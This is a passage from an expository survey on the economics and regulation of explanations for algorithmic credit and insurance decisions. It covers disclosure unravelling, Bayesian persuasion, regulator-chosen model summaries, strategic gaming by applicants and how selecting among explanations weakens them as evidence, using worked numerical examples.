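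Unravelling also fails if recipients do not treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

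A few sceptics cannot protect everybody else. Suppose all the banks have proof again, but 70% of recipients rate a silent bank at 2.5, as if silence meant nothing, while the other 30% correctly work out that silent banks have grade 1 or 2. On average, silence earns

(0.7 × 2.5) + (0.3 × 1.5) = 2.2

This is enough to stop a grade 2 bank from disclosing. An examiner who sees many banks and later learns the truth about them may become more sceptical, but a rejected applicant usually gets one letter and never finds out what it left out.

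The four grades also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. *Information Unraveling Revisited* (Celik, 2011) studies attributes on which tastes differ, such as which variety of a product a seller has. Whether the seller fully reveals the variety then depends on the buyer's preferences. People who receive explanations often differ in what they hope to hear, too. Learning that the address was decisive disappoints an applicant who hoped to qualify by paying off a debt, but helps one who is preparing a discrimination claim. A bank that does not know which of them it is writing to cannot just disclose whatever the recipient would like to hear.

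Most recipients of explanations face a version of the problem that Dye described. The law may oblige the bank to send something, so complete silence is rare, but the bank still withholds all the other explanations it could have sent. If the model has 20 features and the letter mentions three, even an honest bank leaves out 17. The recipient can infer little from the absence of one feature unless she knows that an honest bank would have mentioned it.

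### Explanation games

A person given one explanation can ask for another, and *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) models this as a game between her and an adversary who would like to hide the useful explanation. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000. It tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000, but not that she would also have got it on her actual salary if she had been a man.

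The adversary must tell the truth but can choose which truths to tell, so the game is a form of verifiable disclosure. The applicant wins when she has collected enough counterfactuals to resolve whatever puzzled her about the decision and reveal any prejudicial factor behind it. She can always win eventually, but how long it takes depends on what she is allowed to ask.

If an applicant can only request another counterfactual, the bank chooses which one to give her and can leave the revealing one until last. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,350 ways to change up to three of them (20 + 190 + 1,140), and she may have to go through them all. In the worst case, the number of requests she may need grows exponentially with the number of features.

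If an applicant can name a change and the bank has to say what it would then have decided, she can steer the search herself. Asher and colleagues prove that this search is still hard in general. It is PLS-complete, meaning that each step is easy but no known method is guaranteed to finish quickly.

The game becomes easy if the loan applicant can issue a challenge. She claims that certain facts about her should have been enough for a loan, and the bank has to correct or complete the claim. For example, if she says her salary should have been enough, and it would have been enough for a white applicant, the bank has to say so. The number of challenges she needs grows only in proportion to the number of counterfactuals she is looking for.

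Most of this improvement comes from the rule that the bank must answer helpfully. Asher and colleagues note that a challenge forces the adversary to cooperate, so somebody has to enforce it, perhaps a court or a regulator. An authority with that much power could probably also demand to query the model. Still, the result suggests that a right to a specific answer is worth much more than a right to further explanations that the bank chooses. The right to a specific answer also removes the doubt that stops unravelling, because a bank that must answer a particular question can no longer claim that it has nothing to show.

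### Bayesian persuasion

A provider may also choose how to produce its evidence before it knows what the evidence will be. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor designs an investigation and must by law report its full outcome to a judge. The judge knows how he designed it and why, but he can still persuade her to convict twice as many people as are guilty.

The same numbers apply to a regulator who approves models. Suppose 30 of every 100 models comply with the law, the regulator knows this, and she approves a model if she is at least 50% confident that it complies. Without further evidence she approves none, but if the banks adopt a perfect test, she approves the 30 that comply.

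They can do better with a worse test. Suppose it clears every compliant model and also 3/7 of the non-compliant ones:

Compliant models cleared: 30

Non-compliant models cleared: 70 × 3/7 = 30

Confidence after a pass: 30 / (30 + 30) = 50%

The regulator approves 60 models, although she knows exactly how the test works and that the banks chose it to get as many approvals as possible. She has no reason to refuse, because a model that passes has a 50% chance of complying, which meets her standard.

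| Evidence | Models approved | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 70 |
| Proof of compliance or non-compliance | 30 | 100 |
| Test designed by the banks | 60 | 70 |

The test gives her some information: it raises her confidence that a passing model is compliant from 30% to 50%, and it identifies 40 non-compliant models. But she makes no more correct decisions with it than she would by refusing everyone, because the banks have calibrated the test so that they get all of the benefit.

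Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can benefit a sender more than this one. In this example, at least half of the approved models must be compliant, and only 30 are, so she can't approve more than 60. A stricter standard lowers that maximum. If she needed 90% confidence, the banks could get at most 30 / 0.9 ≈ 33 approvals, of which about three would be mistakes.

An explanation fits this model if the bank commits to a procedure in advance, the recipient knows the procedure, and the bank cannot falsify the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling patients if they want to publish in a major medical journal. A bank would be in a similar position if it announced, before any complaint arrived, that it would explain every refusal using marginal SHAP and last year's applicants. The bank could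 still have chosen that procedure because it tends to produce harmless-looking results, so commitment alone doesn't make an explanation good. The choice of procedure matters just as much when a regulator makes it.

The bank doesn't have to promise to publish every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the sender can hide a result but not falsify it, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender ran. The receiver will then treat a missing result as a failure, as buyers do when a salesman stays silent. This finding doesn't cover the usual kind of selection, where the bank runs several methods and the recipient never learns which ones.

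Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the official report follows the announced procedure only with some probability, and otherwise contains whatever the interested party likes. Suppose that in 20% of cases the bank can replace its test result with a pass. If the regulator knows this, the banks can make up for it with a stricter test, which clears only 2/7 of the non-compliant models:

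(0.8 × 2/7) + 0.2 = 3/7

Overall, the same 60 models pass and she still approves them. But if the banks can replace half of the results, no test is strict enough. Even if the test never cleared a non-compliant model, she would be only 30 / (30 + 35) = 46% confident that a model that passed was compliant, so she would approve none. The banks keep all 60 approvals if they can replace up to 3/7 of the results, but get none if they can replace more.

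### Where attributions fit

If no attribution is the true one, attributions become closer to cheap talk. Suppose that any bank, whatever its model, could find a defensible method that ranks income first. The statement "this method ranks income first" would then be true of all 100 banks, so the regulator's confidence would stay at 30% and she would approve none of them. This would hurt the 30 compliant banks most, because the others could copy anything they showed her.

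The calculation itself, however, limits the bank's control over the explanation. An examiner who has the model, the method and the reference data can repeat it, and the bank cannot get whatever number it likes from a given procedure. Not every bank can find a convenient model either, since the targeted search by Sharma and colleagues succeeded on only 15 of 23 datasets.

How close an attribution comes to cheap talk therefore depends on how many non-compliant banks could have produced it. Suppose all compliant banks can show a reassuring attribution and so can a share $s$ of the others. If every bank that can show one does so, the regulator's confidence on seeing it is

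$$\frac{30}{30+70s}$$

The attribution proves that a model is good when $s=0$ and is uninformative when $s=1$. At $s=3/7$ she approves 60 models, as many as with the test that the banks designed, although here nobody committed to anything. An explanation that is true of all the good models and some of the bad ones can therefore have the same effect as a biased test.

If we use 15 out of 23 as a rough stand-in for $s$, the confidence is about 40%. That fraction counts datasets rather than banks, but it illustrates an intermediate case, where the attribution is informative and still isn't enough to get the model approved.

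When an examiner can recalculate an attribution, it is better described as verifiable but selected evidence. For an applicant who has only the letter, the same attribution is closer to cheap talk, because she can't confirm that the bank ran SHAP at all and must rely on whatever penalty the bank would face for lying. Persuasion with full commitment is still mostly hypothetical here, because the rules that Chou and colleagues reviewed do not require registered plans.

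A recipient should look for verifiable evidence that a bank with something to hide could not have produced. Such evidence can be useful even if the bank would rather she didn't know the truth, whereas she learns from cheap talk only to the extent that the bank wants her to know it.

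## When the regulator chooses what is explained

In Bayesian persuasion, the bank designs the test, but a regulator could design it herself by telling every bank which facts about its model to report and what requirements those facts must meet. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) studied how well this works when the model is too complicated for her to fully understand.

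Blattner and colleagues started from the economics of delegation, in which one party limits the options in advance and leaves the choice to another, who knows more but has different preferences. According to the reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), Holmström showed that the closer the two parties' preferences are, the more freedom the first should allow. In the usual version, the party setting the limits can see which option the other picks. In their version, the regulator sees only a short summary of the lender's model. She can forbid particular summaries, but she can't distinguish between two models with the same summary.

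### What each side controls

The summary is a linear regression. The regulator chooses a few variables $S$, and the regression finds the weights on them that come closest to reproducing the model's predictions for all applicants. For a model $f$, the summary is

$$e(f)=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\right]$$

where $x_S$ contains an applicant's values for the chosen variables and a constant. This is a surrogate whose form the regulator has fixed. Blattner and colleagues assume that the lender wants the most accurate predictions, measured by squared error, and that the regulator knows the distribution of the data.

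The regulator announces the weights $\beta^P$ that the summary must have, and the lender picks any model that satisfies them. By the paper's Proposition 1, it picks

$$\hat f(x)=x_S'\beta^P+r^A(x)$$

Here $r^A(x)$ is the remainder, the part of the lender's favourite model that the model's summary leaves out. The regulator controls the summarised part, and the lender keeps the remainder as it would have been without regulation. A regression's remainder is uncorrelated with the variables in the regression, so the squared error splits into one part that depends only on the summary and another that depends only on the remainder. The lender therefore gains nothing by adjusting the remainder to compensate for the regulation.

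The paper illustrates this with two yes-or-no variables. To put (invented) numbers on it, suppose half of a bank's applicants have low incomes and 30% live in listed postcodes, with no connection between the two. The bank's most accurate model predicts these chances of repayment, in per cent:

| | Other postcode | Listed postcode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Low income | 76 | 56 | 70 |
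| Average | 83 | 73 | 80 |

Any predictions for the four groups fit the formula

$$f=\theta_0+\theta_1(x_1-0.5)+\theta_2(x_2-0.3)+\theta_{12}(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.3)$$

where $x_1$ is 1 for a low income and $x_2$ is 1 for a listed postcode. The overall average $\theta_0$ is 80. The income gap $\theta_1$ is −20 and the postcode gap $\theta_2$ is −10. The last coefficient, $\theta_{12}$, is also −20, because a listed postcode costs a low-income applicant 20 points and costs others nothing.

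If the summary uses only income, the regulator controls $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and the bank controls $\theta_2$ and $\theta_{12}$. She can set the average prediction for each income group, but the bank decides how predictions within each group depend on postcode. If the summary uses only postcode, she controls $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$, and the bank controls $\theta_1$ and $\theta_{12}$.

### Aiming the explanation at the conflict

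Suppose the regulator objects only to the difference between the two postcode groups' averages. A summary based on income does not help her, because she does not object to its averages of 90 and 70. The bank's model therefore already complies, and the 10-point gap remains. With a summary based on the postcode, she can require an average of 80 in both groups. The bank then takes 3 points off everyone outside the listed postcodes and adds 7 to everyone in them, which produces exactly the model she wanted.

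But if she had chosen the variable that best describes the model, she would have chosen income. It accounts for 70% of the variation in the bank's predictions, and the postcode for only 15%. Blattner and colleagues distinguish a general explainer, which captures as much as possible of a model's average behaviour, from a targeted explainer, which captures the disagreement between regulator and lender. Many existing explanation tools are of the general kind. If $f$ is the lender's ideal model and $f^P$ is the regulator's, the paper proves that the best variables for her are those that minimise

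$$\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-f^P(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\right]$$

If the regulator objects to a gap between two groups, the most useful variables to include in the summary are those that best predict group membership. They need not predict repayment well, and the lender's model need not use group membership. If the summary can include membership itself, she needs only each group's average score.

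### When a simple model is better

The regulator could instead ban complex models and allow only formulas short enough to read. She would then control the whole formula, but it would ignore useful information. Blattner and colleagues prove that she should prefer a complex model with a constrained summary if

$$\min_{\beta}\mathbb{E}\left[(f-f^P-x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\right]<\min_{\beta}\mathbb{E}\left[(f^P-x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\right]$$

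The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary using variables $S_2$ does not capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple formula using variables $S_1$ does not reproduce. The table applies this to the invented bank. Each entry is the average squared difference between the model in use and the one the regulator wants.

| Postcode gap she wants | Complex model, income summary | Complex model, postcode summary | Simple model using income |
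|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, half the present gap | 5.25 | 0 | 26.25 |
| None | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 10 points in favour of listed postcodes | 84 | 0 | 42 |

If the two sides nearly agree, even a badly aimed summary is better than a simple model. As they disagree more, the simple model becomes better than the income summary. It never becomes better than the postcode summary, but only because the whole disagreement here concerns a single variable.

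Some differences between a model's vendor and its buyer don't call for any constraint on the model. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model built for a different mix of patients, but the hospital and vendor agree on the right prediction for each type of patient. A flexible model will give that prediction if the vendor has enough data on the types of patient the hospital treats. A simple formula has to compromise between types of patient, and the vendor and hospital would want different compromises, so requiring simplicity would create a conflict.

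### The credit study

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on the credit records of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the models on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. The lender's complex model, built from decision trees, used 518 variables to predict whether someone would repay over the next two years. The regulator also valued accuracy, but wanted a smaller gap between the average scores of minority applicants and everyone else. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, and no model used it as an input. Each explainer described five variables, and each simple model was a linear formula with five.

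The approval gap in the table assumes the lender accepts everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. Lower Brier scores are better, and predicting the average for everyone would score about 0.130.

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Average score gap (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, lender's free choice | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
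| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, regulator's ideal | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |

By constraining a handful of weights, the regulator removed most or all of the approval gap from a model with 518 inputs. The simple models predicted worse and left a larger gap than either explainer. (The paper's introduction says that a simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point, but in its results 1.0 is the gap that remains under the regulator's simple model.)

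The targeted explainer's near-zero gap depends on the cut-off for approval. The gap in average scores fell only from 10.1 points to 4.0, and the regulator's simple model did slightly better on that measure. The invented bank shows how equal average scores can still leave approvals unequal. After the regulator equalises the two averages, the higher-income and low-income groups score 87 and 73 outside the listed postcodes, and 97 and 63 inside them. A bank that approves everyone above 75 now accepts half of each postcode group. But a bank that approves everyone above 70 accepts everybody outside the listed postcodes and half of those inside, as it did before the regulator intervened. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results if the regulator constrains decisions instead of scores.

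Most of the regulator's gain came from constraining the lender at all. The published figures imply that she treated one point of score gap as about as bad as an extra 0.0031 on the Brier score. By that rough measure, the general explainer took her 57% of the way from the lender's free choice to her ideal, and the targeted explainer took her 66%. Her own simple model was about as bad for her as letting the lender choose freely.

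The study is weaker evidence against readable models than it may appear, because "simple" meant using only five variables. A linear formula with all 518 variables had a Brier score of 0.0959, close to the decision trees' 0.0934, so the simple models lost accuracy mainly because they ignored the other 513. A formula based on a single commercial credit score had a Brier score of 0.1031, the same as the complex model under the targeted constraint, but the study does not report that formula's approval gap. The results held when the simple models could use 10 or 20 variables, but the researchers did not test a long, fully disclosed formula as an alternative form of regulation.

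In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model would predict in a downturn. The researchers simulated a downturn by assuming that 50,000 people recently refused a credit card would all default in bad times and all repay in good times. The general and targeted explainers both gave a downturn error of about 0.156, compared with 0.178 when the lender chose freely and 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. Targeting made little difference because both explainers selected signs of past credit trouble. In the fairness test, the general explainer had favoured such signs, while the targeted one included signs of access to credit, such as the average card limit.

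Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender and the regulator both prefer the constrained complex models to simple ones. For the lender, this is true only if the regulator picks the simple model. The lender gave good times a weight of 80% and bad times 20%. With those weights, its overall error was 0.131 under the targeted constraint and 0.142 under the regulator's simple model, but it would have been 0.123 under a simple model the lender chose itself.

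### A reply to the ambiguity argument

Bordt and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings because a provider can choose among many defensible ones. Blattner and colleagues give that choice to the regulator, without claiming that any explanation is the true one. The invented bank's income and postcode summaries are quite different and both correct, but the bank can't take advantage of this once the regulator requires one of them. The required summary leaves out most of the model, yet it still constrains a lender that would rather ignore it. So an explanation can be useful when interests conflict, even if it is incomplete and other explanations are also correct.

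A bank would also find it harder to change a regression summary than marginal SHAP by choosing another model. With the duplicate flags, it could shift all the SHAP credit by changing its formula. But the regression uses only the scores of real applicants, which were the same under every formula, so a summary based on the postcode would not have changed.

The regulator has to choose the variables, the method and the data, because a bank that chose the variable would pick income, and one that supplied the data could leave out inconvenient applicants. Blattner and colleagues note that lenders may control the training data, but their theorems assume that the regulator knows its distribution. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) assumes that the regulator cannot observe what providers know and must expect them to misreport it.

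In the credit study, the regulator knew even more, because her required weights came from a second complex model, trained for her goals on the same data as the lender's model. A regulator who could train such a model might simply tell the lender to use it. She could manage with less if she knew each applicant's group membership, since she would then only have to set two averages.

Someone also has to run the lender's model on the agreed applicants and report the regression truthfully. If the lender does this, the regulator has to trust it or check its work. If the regulator does it herself, she has query access, and her targeted explanation is much like the direct tests that Bordt and colleagues recommend. When group membership is available, the explanation is a comparison of the groups' average scores. The result therefore supports tests that a regulator designs more than it supports the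 explanations that banks send to applicants, who cannot require any particular summary.

The regulator must also know how the lender's aims differ from its own. Proposition 1 assumes that the lender wants only accuracy, so the remainder contains its honest best predictions. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that designers may also shirk or indulge their biases, because they do not bear the full social cost of poor decisions. A lender with such motives could comply on the summarised variables but act on those motives in the remainder. For instance, it could lower the scores of low-income applicants in the listed postcodes and raise those of their better-off neighbours by the same amount. The postcode average would not change, so a summary based on the postcode would not reveal the adjustment.

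Blattner and colleagues have revised the theory since they first published it. In the 2021 version, complex models were preferable if the conflict was small relative to the uncertainty about the true state of the world. In the 2024 version, they mostly set that uncertainty aside and examine how well a simple formula could reproduce the regulator's ideal model. They add that the result on targeted explainers also holds for a regulator who has only beliefs about the data and would minimise the expected loss.

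### When to check

A regulator must also decide when to examine a model. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) compare three kinds of rules: those that apply before training, such as a ban on certain inputs, those that apply between training and use, and those that apply to outcomes afterwards. A constraint on explanations can apply between training and use, before the model has harmed anyone.

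In their example, a lender can adopt a risky, a conservative or an imprecise lending rule. A quarter of the time, the lender's training data show that bad times are certain. Otherwise, they show that good times are likely. The regulator wants the conservative rule when bad times are certain and the risky one when good times are likely, but the lender always prefers the risky rule. The table gives each side's average payoff, where $c$ is the cost of inspecting the model.

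| Regulation | Regulator | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty for bad outcomes | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before use | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

A heavy penalty for bad outcomes makes the lender choose the conservative rule every time, because even a sensible risk can turn out badly. If the regulator inspects the model, she can penalize the lender for choosing the wrong rule rather than for bad luck. She can save three-quarters of the cost of inspection by inspecting only after a bad outcome, as long as the penalty for choosing the wrong rule is severe enough to deter the lender.

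If the regulator cannot fully understand the rules, the inspection works only with a suitable summary. A summary based on overall similarity might group the risky rule with the conservative one, and she could not then enforce the choice between them. A summary that separates the risky rule from the other two is enough, even if it does not distinguish the conservative rule from the imprecise one.

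Gillis and colleagues also discuss a stress test, in which the regulator runs the model on cases she has selected instead of summarising how it treats a few variables. The test may be easier to do, and it suits a regulator who can name the kinds of applicant she is worried about but not the variables that cause the problem.

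## Why firms explain more or less than they could

In the model by Blattner and colleagues, a regulator fixes the summary and therefore how much each lender reveals. Without such a regulator, the firm decides how much to reveal. It might reveal little to hide discrimination, to keep applicants from exploiting the information, or to keep rivals from copying its model. In some circumstances, though, a firm does better by revealing everything.

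### When people can change the features

Models often use features that predict an outcome without causing it. If an employer reveals that its model favours people who wear glasses, applicants will start wearing glasses and the feature will stop being predictive. These applicants are gaming the model, which means changing a feature to look more qualified than they are. Fair Isaac, an American credit-scoring company, keeps its exact formula secret to prevent gaming.

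Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, asked whether a firm could gain from publishing its decision rule even if everyone games it. In their model, a firm wants to hire talented applicants but can't tell who they are. It can see who wears glasses and who has a qualification. Talented applicants are more likely to wear glasses. The qualification makes anyone more productive and is easier for talented applicants to get. If the rule is secret, applicants decide whether to get the qualification without knowing that the firm considers glasses, and then the firm hires. If the firm publishes the rule, it sets the rule before applicants act. Everyone then puts on glasses and decides whether to get the qualification.

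Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are talented, and 40 of the talented applicants and 10 of the others wear glasses. The job pays €10,000. A talented employee produces €16,000, an untalented one produces nothing, and the qualification adds €6,000 to what either produces.

If the firm keeps its rule secret, it can hire the 50 people with glasses, for a profit of 40 × 6 − 10 × 10 = 140. A talented applicant already has an 80% chance of getting the job, so the qualification is worth at most 20% of the salary of 10, or 2. If it costs talented applicants 5, nobody gets it. Once the firm publishes the rule, glasses no longer help, and talented applicants need the qualification to stand out. If it costs untalented applicants 12, more than the job pays, only the talented get it. The firm then hires the 50 talented applicants, for a profit of 50 × (16 + 6 − 10) = 600.

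The table varies the cost of the qualification. The applicants' gain is their total pay minus what they spend on qualifying.

| Cost to talented / others | Firm's profit, secret | Firm's profit, published | Applicants' gain, secret | Applicants' gain, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 14 | 140 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 5 / 12 | 140 | 600 | 500 | 250 |
| 5 / 9 | 140 | 400 | 500 | 300 |
| 1 / 1.5 | 440 | 400 | 375 | 875 |

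Publishing helps the firm in the middle rows because it leads people to qualify who otherwise wouldn't. In the third row everyone qualifies, so the firm can no longer pick out the talented. It gains only because the qualification adds more than 3.4 to each person's output. In the first row nobody qualifies either way, and in the last everybody does, so publishing only deprives the firm of a useful clue.

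Applicants lose as a group in both rows where the firm gains. Wang and colleagues also report a range of costs in which both sides gain, but this looks doubtful, because in their secret case the firm hires everyone who qualifies, and the untalented applicants who don't qualify would do better by qualifying.

The main result depends on there being a feature that people can improve and that really matters to the firm, as paying off debts might for a lender. It also depends on how applicants behave when the rule is secret. In the second row, the talented applicants could all qualify without knowing the rule, and the firm would earn 600 while keeping it secret. Wang and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the outcome best for them, in which nobody qualifies.

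### Partial explanations that do no harm

Firms usually reveal only part of a model's rule, and people who act on a partial explanation can end up worse off. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car insurer to study this. The insurer chooses a model, quotes a driver a premium and explains it. The driver may then make changes, at some cost, before getting a final quote. The driver's response is harmful if it leaves them worse off than doing nothing.

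Suppose the insurer explains its model with a surrogate, which suggests that a tracking device would save the driver €120. The device costs her €80, so she installs it, but the real model lowers her premium by only €50. She has lost €30. To rule this out for drivers with any costs, the surrogate must never overstate a saving:

$$f(x_0)-f(x)\le g(x_0)-g(x)$$

Here $g$ is the real model, $f$ is the surrogate, $x_0$ describes the driver now, and $x$ is any change that would lower her actual premium. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a surrogate that meets it could still predict savings from changes that raise the premium.

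An insurer can avoid the problem by using a counterfactual explanation to recommend one specific change and state the exact premium that would follow. The driver compares the saving with what the change would cost her and either accepts or does nothing, so she can't end up worse off if the insurer honors the stated premium. In a test by Vo and colleagues on 100 simulated people, LIME led 95% into harmful responses and another local approximation misled 49%, while even randomly chosen recommendations misled nobody. The first two figures are high partly because the simulated people trusted the local approximations no matter how far they moved from their starting points.

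They also prove that recommendations can produce any harmless response that another type of explanation can. A practical method for doing this requires the insurer to know enough about its customers that those with the same records would respond to the same explanation in the same way. For instance, it could ask them beforehand whether they would prefer a driving course or a tracking device.

Without full disclosure, the driver loses the chance to find the change that suits her best. If a course saves €100 and costs her €90, she gains €10 by accepting, but she may never learn that a €20 change to her car would have saved €70. The insurer picks the recommendation, so even one that does her no harm may have been chosen for the insurer's benefit. Vo and colleagues show that firms can do this. In their simulation on German credit data, a lender that chose its model and recommendations together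 to improve its predictions scored 0.90 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 with ordinary counterfactuals, and 84% of applicants followed its advice.

### Explanation and competition

Customers who can choose between firms may treat explanations as part of the product. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model a regulator and two firms. The regulator sets a level of explanation, from nothing to everything. If the rule is optional, each firm then decides whether to follow it. The firms next choose their quality, then their prices, and finally each customer picks a firm. Explaining costs nothing, and a customer's benefit from firm $i$ is

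$$\theta q_i-p_i-t(1-\xi)\,|x-e_i|$$

where $q_i$ is quality, $p_i$ is price, and $\theta$ is how much this customer values quality. The distance $|x-e_i|$ measures how badly the firm's explanation method suits the customer, $t$ is how much customers mind this, and $\xi$ is the level of explanation. One firm might use SHAP and the other LIME, for example. Customers will pay extra for the method that suits them, which lets both firms charge more. Fuller explanations suit everyone, so this advantage disappears and the firms compete harder on price.

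Suppose the firms use different methods, $t$ is €100, and there are 1,000 customers, who care more about explanations than quality. Each firm spends €1,000 on quality. If both must explain at the required level, the model gives these results:

| Required explanation | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | €100 | €49,000 |
| 50% | €50 | €24,000 |
| 90% | €10 | €4,000 |
| 98% | €2 | €0 |
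| 100% | €0 | −€1,000 |

In this example, if the required level of explanation exceeds 98%, the firms cannot recover what they spend on quality, so they leave the market and customers lose the product. A mandate for full explanation can therefore hurt the people it is meant to help. Up to 98%, customers gain from both lower prices and better explanations. If the firms use the same method, the model has no stable outcome once the required level exceeds 64%, but it does not predict that customers would then be worse off.

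Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that mandates generally raise total welfare. A mandate adds nothing if customers choose mainly by quality, because explaining has no effect on profits and firms may as well do it voluntarily. If customers care more about explanations, firms with different methods don't explain fully when unregulated, even though doing so would cost them nothing. Under an optional rule, at most one of them explains, the one with the better product.

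A sparse explanation can thus come from a firm that has nothing to hide and wants to avoid a price war. But the model covers customers who can compare explanations before buying, while a rejected loan applicant usually sees one only after the decision. The model also leaves out gaming and copying by rivals, because the researchers knew of no evidence that explanations had led to copying in practice.

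### Claims about gaming and trade secrets

Decision-makers nevertheless commonly cite gaming and trade secrecy as their reasons for withholding information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that such claims can shield conduct against the public interest. A bank risks lawsuits, criticism and competition by disclosing more about its model, while most of the benefits go to applicants and the public. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure, especially if the model is biased or the bank has spent too little on improving it.

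Both concerns can be legitimate. According to the article, however, a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold. The model must measure its target imprecisely enough to be gamed. The disclosure must concern features that people can change, changing them must be easy enough to be worthwhile, and the change must improve the applicant's result without making them more deserving of it.

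A charity that wants committed staff could safely announce that it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, because few people without that commitment would do it. If it looked for a single ten-hour stint, applicants could easily game the rule, but the stint would also be poor evidence of commitment. A lender can't cite gaming as a reason to hide that its model uses age, or what data it trained the model on, because applicants can't change either.

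Trade secrecy is meant to let innovators recover their investment before rivals copy them. Competitors normally have the right to take a product apart or invent the same thing independently, which limits this protection. Rivals can't do either with a lender's model, because its output is scattered across thousands of private decisions and only the lender has the data. Secrecy may then last much longer than the investment justifies, particularly if the lender collected the data cheaply in its ordinary business. The argument for secrecy is weaker still if a public body paid to develop the model.

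The article proposes testing these claims by having decision-makers publish how often they wrongly approve and wrongly refuse people in each social group. These rates don't show applicants how to game the model or rivals how to copy it. An overall error rate would not be enough, because a model that is wrong 10% of the time could be right for 97% of one group and only 65% of another.

A model that makes few errors in any group is usually hard to game, and its developer may have a good claim to some trade secrecy. If a model often approves people it should reject and rejects people it should approve, it is hardly worth copying, and people who adapt to it may be correcting its mistakes rather than gaming it. For models in between, the type of error matters. A lender that already approves many people who don't repay has shown little concern about the error that gaming would cause, so its fear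 of gaming is less credible.

The test is harder to apply to lending than this suggests, because a lender does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. The article accepts that the right decision is usually unknown and suggests reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. It treats suspicious error rates as a reason to demand a justification and further disclosure, not as proof of misconduct. It concedes that the best available rule is sometimes a secret one that people could game if they knew it, if a better rule would cost too much. An oversight body could then examine the details without making them public.

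### What a sparse explanation suggests

Since honest firms also have reasons to say little, a recipient can't treat every omission as an admission, as the unravelling argument would suggest. Suppose an applicant thinks that 20% of banks discriminate. If 90% of those banks would send a short explanation, and so would 60% of the others, getting one raises her suspicion only to 27%. (These figures and the ones below are invented.)

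The kind of information a bank leaves out may be better evidence of its motives than the amount. A bank that fears gaming might omit from its letter a feature that applicants can easily fake, but that fear wouldn't explain omitting their age. Trade secrecy could explain why a bank withholds its formula, but not why it withholds its error rates for each group.

An examiner can therefore learn more by asking for something that an honest bank has little reason to refuse. Suppose she starts with the same 27% suspicion and asks for the error rates. If 90% of discriminating banks would refuse but only 20% of other banks would, a refusal raises her suspicion to 63%. If 60% of the other banks would also refuse, perhaps because they have never calculated the rates, her suspicion rises only to 36%.

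## What a selected explanation is still worth as evidence

Bordt and colleagues expect an explanation to be weak evidence when the explainer can choose it freely. How weak depends on how many explanations the bank tried, whether they were really different, and whether there are models for which no attempt produces the explanation the bank wants.

### How quickly selection weakens the evidence

In this section, a model is sound if it does not rely on the postcode, and an explanation is clean if it does not list the postcode among the main features. A try is one combination of model, method, settings and reference data. As in the earlier invented example, suppose a single try gives a clean explanation 90% of the time if the model is sound and 30% of the time if it is not. If the bank fixed its choices in advance, a clean explanation has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a recipient's confidence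 that the model is sound from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose the bank makes $k$ independent tries and sends a clean explanation if it finds one. It comes away with nothing only if every try fails, which has a probability of $0.1^k$ for a sound model and $0.7^k$ for an unsound one. The likelihood ratio of a clean explanation is therefore

$$\frac{1-0.1^k}{1-0.7^k}$$

| Tries | Unsound banks with a clean explanation | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a clean explanation | Confidence if every try failed |
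|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.00 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.94 | 66% | 2% |
| 3 | 66% | 1.52 | 60% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 83% | 1.20 | 55% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.03 | 51% | almost 0 |

Extra tries help unsound banks a great deal but add little for sound banks, which usually succeed the first time. After ten tries, nearly all unsound banks have a clean explanation to send. Ten tries is not many, since the study of disagreement between attribution methods applied six methods to each prediction, and changing their settings would allow more.

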